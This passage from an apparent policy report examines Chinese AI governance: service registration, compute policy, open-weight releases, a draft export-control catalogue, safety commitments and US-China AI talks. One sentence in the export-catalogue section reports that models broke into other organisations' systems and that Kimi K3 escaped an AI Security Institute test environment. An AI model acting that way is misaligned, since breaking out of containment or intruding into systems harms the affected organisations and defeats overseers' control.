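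The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and 611 by 1 November 2025. Local offices have continued to announce small batches since then. Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026), a Chinese business news report, lists headlines about three new services in Shanghai in June 2026 and two in Beijing in July. The totals count services, and one company may have several. They also leave out applications that the regulator rejected or companies withdrew, so they can't show how strict the regulator is.

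The state started this system, wrote its terms and can enforce them. Companies do most of the testing, but they have less freedom than under the EU's code of practice, because the standard fixes the sample sizes and pass marks.

### Planned data centres and domestic chips

The state also plays a large part in compute, but central and local governments do not always have the same aims. In 2022 the central government approved eight computing hubs and ten data centre clusters under its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" plan, which was meant to move computing work from the crowded east to western provinces with cheaper land and electricity. Provinces and cities then competed to attract the projects, and many built more than they could use. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025, citing Chinese media, that up to 80% of the newly built capacity was idle.

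China's industry ministry put the country's computing power for AI at 788 × 10¹⁸ operations a second in mid-2025, measured on 16-bit numbers. That equals the theoretical peak of roughly 790,000 H100 chips. The US approved 879,868 chips for export to China between December 2025 and May 2026, but Beijing held back their import. These chips could have about doubled the mid-2025 total if most were as fast as the H200.

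Cities also subsidise demand with compute vouchers. A start-up rents chips from an approved supplier and the city pays part of the bill. In July 2025 Shanghai set aside 600 million yuan (about $84 million) for such vouchers, which would support 2 billion yuan of rentals if the city paid 30% of each bill. This helps small developers, but the sum is small compared with the $98 billion of Chinese AI investment expected for 2025, according to Chatham House. Vouchers can also subsidise the biggest cloud companies, as Davies and Vipra warned about similar schemes elsewhere.

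Chinese authorities have used both financial incentives and orders to promote domestic chips. Press reports from November 2025 said that some provinces had cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used these chips, and that the central government had told state-funded data centres to stop using foreign ones. Private developers were freer to refuse. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train on Huawei's chips, but the company returned to Nvidia's after technical problems.

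By late 2026 that room had shrunk. Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026) reports that Alibaba was training its next Qwen model on chips it had designed itself, and that DeepSeek was reportedly using Huawei chips for its next flagship. Alibaba and Tencent had told investors that Chinese labs would increasingly have to rely on domestic chips. This was partly because the US rule on rented chips, issued in November, had closed off an alternative. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

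### Who started publishing the weights

Researchers were among the first in China to publish a large model. In August 2022, a month after BLOOM's release, a group at Tsinghua University released GLM-130B, which has 130 billion parameters and was trained on about 400 billion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about four-fifths of BLOOM's total. BLOOM was trained on a public supercomputer, whereas Zhipu AI, a start-up that grew out of Tsinghua, paid for GLM-130B's computing. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, later published its own models. Alibaba released its first open Qwen model in August 2023, and DeepSeek released its first models that November.

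The companies had commercial reasons to release open weights. Alibaba rents out computing power, and developers who adopt Qwen need somewhere to run it. DeepSeek was backed by a hedge fund and had less need for quick revenue. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that keeping a model closed gives only a temporary advantage, and that openness earns respect and attracts talented staff. For Moonshot, a start-up little known outside China, free weights were a way to win foreign users who would not send their data to a Chinese API. Xiaomi makes its money from phones, appliances and cars, so it gives up little by publishing its MiMo models. The chip shortage probably also encouraged open releases, since people who download a model supply their own computing power.

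China's national AI plan of 2017 made open source one of its four basic principles, five years before GLM-130B. But the plan did not require companies to publish their models, and several large ones, including Baidu, kept their best models closed for years without any known penalty. Officials paid the closest attention after open release had succeeded. Liang met the premier, Li Qiang, in January 2025, as R1 was making DeepSeek famous, and in August the State Council, China's cabinet, promised support for open-source communities in its "AI Plus" policy.

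It seems that the state created favourable conditions for open-weight release and that companies chose the release strategy. They could also change it. In 2025, Alibaba withheld the weights of its largest models, Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, but kept publishing smaller ones.

### The draft export catalogue

On 16 October 2026, the state began to set limits when the ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export-control catalogue. Greenberg Traurig's *China’s Proposed Biopharma And AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) counts 23 of them in AI. Six of these would be banned from export and 17 would need a licence, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

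Core technology for large models, including weights and source code, could need a licence if the model meets any one of three conditions: at least 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a "world-leading" level of ability. The first is the same number as in Biden's 2023 order and California's SB 53. The second matters more for Chinese models because many of them use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the rule of thumb for training compute counts only that fraction. DeepSeek-V3, published in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

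6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about 3% of the compute threshold but a third of the parameter threshold. A model with the same proportions, scaled up to the threshold of 2 trillion parameters, would still fall well short of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold unless its developer used about ten times as much training text.

Training data can also bring a model under the controls. The draft would ban the export of models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class under Chinese law, and restrict the export of those trained on the next class, "important data". The restriction would not apply if important data made up no more than 0.1% of the training data and several safety conditions were met. If officials measure that share in tokens, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens could include up to 15 billion tokens of important data.

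Much depends on how the model leaves the country:

| How foreigners would get the model | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API | Outside the controls |
| From the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
| As newly published open weights | Automatic licence |
| As weights that are already public | Exempt |
| As weights licensed to one foreign customer | Ordinary licence, if the technology is restricted |

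AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) confirms the exclusion for APIs. The state newspaper Global Times, in *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China*, describes the automatic licence as "immediate approval upon filing" and presents it as proof that China supports open source. The newspaper gives the government's side, but the terms support its account for ordinary models. Officials would learn of each release but apparently could not refuse it.

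An automatic licence could not cover a technology on the banned list, which includes AI for cyberattacks and for generating malicious code. It is unclear when a general-purpose model that is good at these tasks would count as banned. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies classifying their own technology to check its actual functions and intended use as well as its technical scores. The uncertainty gives developers a reason to avoid anything close to the banned categories.

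The catalogue was still a draft when the comment period ended in mid-November, but one requirement took effect immediately, on 16 October. Anyone who transfers a listed technology abroad, including by licensing model weights, must first register the transfer with the commerce ministry. The requirement also covers transfers that were already under way.

Several companies became more careful that autumn. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights. The draft probably prompted some of this caution, but not all of it. Z.ai had already carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems when it published GLM-5.3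 in August, two months before the draft appeared. Alibaba had held back flagship weights before, presumably to sell access. The companies may also have been worried by the summer's incidents, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, or by Moonshot's Kimi K3, which escaped from a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute.

### What registration cannot reach

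Registration applies to services in China, so it affects downloadable models only indirectly. If a company in Chengdu downloads a DeepSeek model and offers it to the public as a legal adviser, it has to register the service, and under the 2024 standard it is supposed to use a registered base model. A developer that wants Chinese companies to build on its weights therefore has good reason to register them. If the company used the same weights only to sort its own contracts, the rules would not apply.

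Firms and criminals abroad can download the weights without any obligation to the CAC. Ding and Anderson cite a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that hackers used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Registration could not have prevented this. The export draft would at least apply before publication, when the developer can still address a dangerous ability. BLOOM's licence was meant to control users after release, and the Chinese state has no better means of controlling them once the files are abroad.

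### Safety promises and the researchers behind them

China's AI Industry Alliance announced voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, with 17 signatories including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models, and support research on frontier risks. These commitments are close to what US companies promised the White House in 2023. They fall short of the Seoul text because they don't include setting risk thresholds or withholding a model that crosses them.

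The alliance is hard to classify as public or private. Its members are mostly companies and research bodies, but several ministries guided its creation and its secretariat is at an institute under the industry ministry. Signing may therefore have been easier than refusing, although no penalty for refusal is known.

Researchers have supplied much of the technical content that the companies' promises lack. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published the second version of a framework for managing frontier risks in July 2026. A Beijing institute led by the scientist Zeng Yi runs a set of safety tests. Zeng also co-led a paper for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based body that grew out of an annual event hosted by the CAC. The paper, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), lists contributors from Alibaba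 Cloud, Huawei, Tencent and MiniMax, and from European universities.

The paper proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party can control, what it knows and how well it can respond. Governments would set the legal limits, companies would build safety into development and release, and researchers would provide tests and evidence. Under this principle, a developer that runs a model behind an API would be responsible for monitoring it, while one that publishes weights would have to do nearly all its safety work before release. The paper also recommends that developers of models with severe and irreversible risks test them before deployment and keep the ability to roll them back or shut them down, which is impossible for weights that others have downloaded. Taken literally, this would rule out open release of the most dangerous models, but the paper calls only for better coordination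 on open models and does not specify which models would be too dangerous to release openly.

It also found that only six of the 24 countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. The authors chose the countries and judged them from public documents, so the figure describes only their sample.

### The dialogue with the United States

The state's lead is much clearer in dealings between governments. According to the Chinese account in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), China and the United States agreed during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026 to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would take place by November, according to *U.S. and China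 agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

The US and Chinese accounts are similar in substance but use different terms. The White House said the leaders had agreed to speak of "super intelligence", while China's foreign ministry kept to "AI", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The two sides also count the meetings differently. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that a first AI dialogue had already taken place within the two countries' trade talks, Yicai reported. The US administration describes the November talks as the first, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

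Neither government has published a definition of an incident. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says both would first need to make their large AI companies report serious incidents at home, then agree on when to tell each other. Only governments can open the channel, but it would depend on companies' reports. Bessent also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, which would bring the talks closer to a release norm. A treaty with inspections is still far off. Chatham House argues that China cannot accept outside access to confidential weights and training processes. Chinese companies have already published the weights of some models, so for those models the remaining obstacle is access to the training process.

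Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry, in its account, says AI should stay under human control but mentions no specific limits on military systems.

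It is uncertain whether the separate November round took place. On 8 October a foreign ministry spokeswoman declined to give a date and referred the question to the responsible department, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. A Taiwanese newspaper report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, later gave the date as 27 November and named Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng as the leaders of the September session. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as due that month. By early December neither government was known to have confirmed that it was held.
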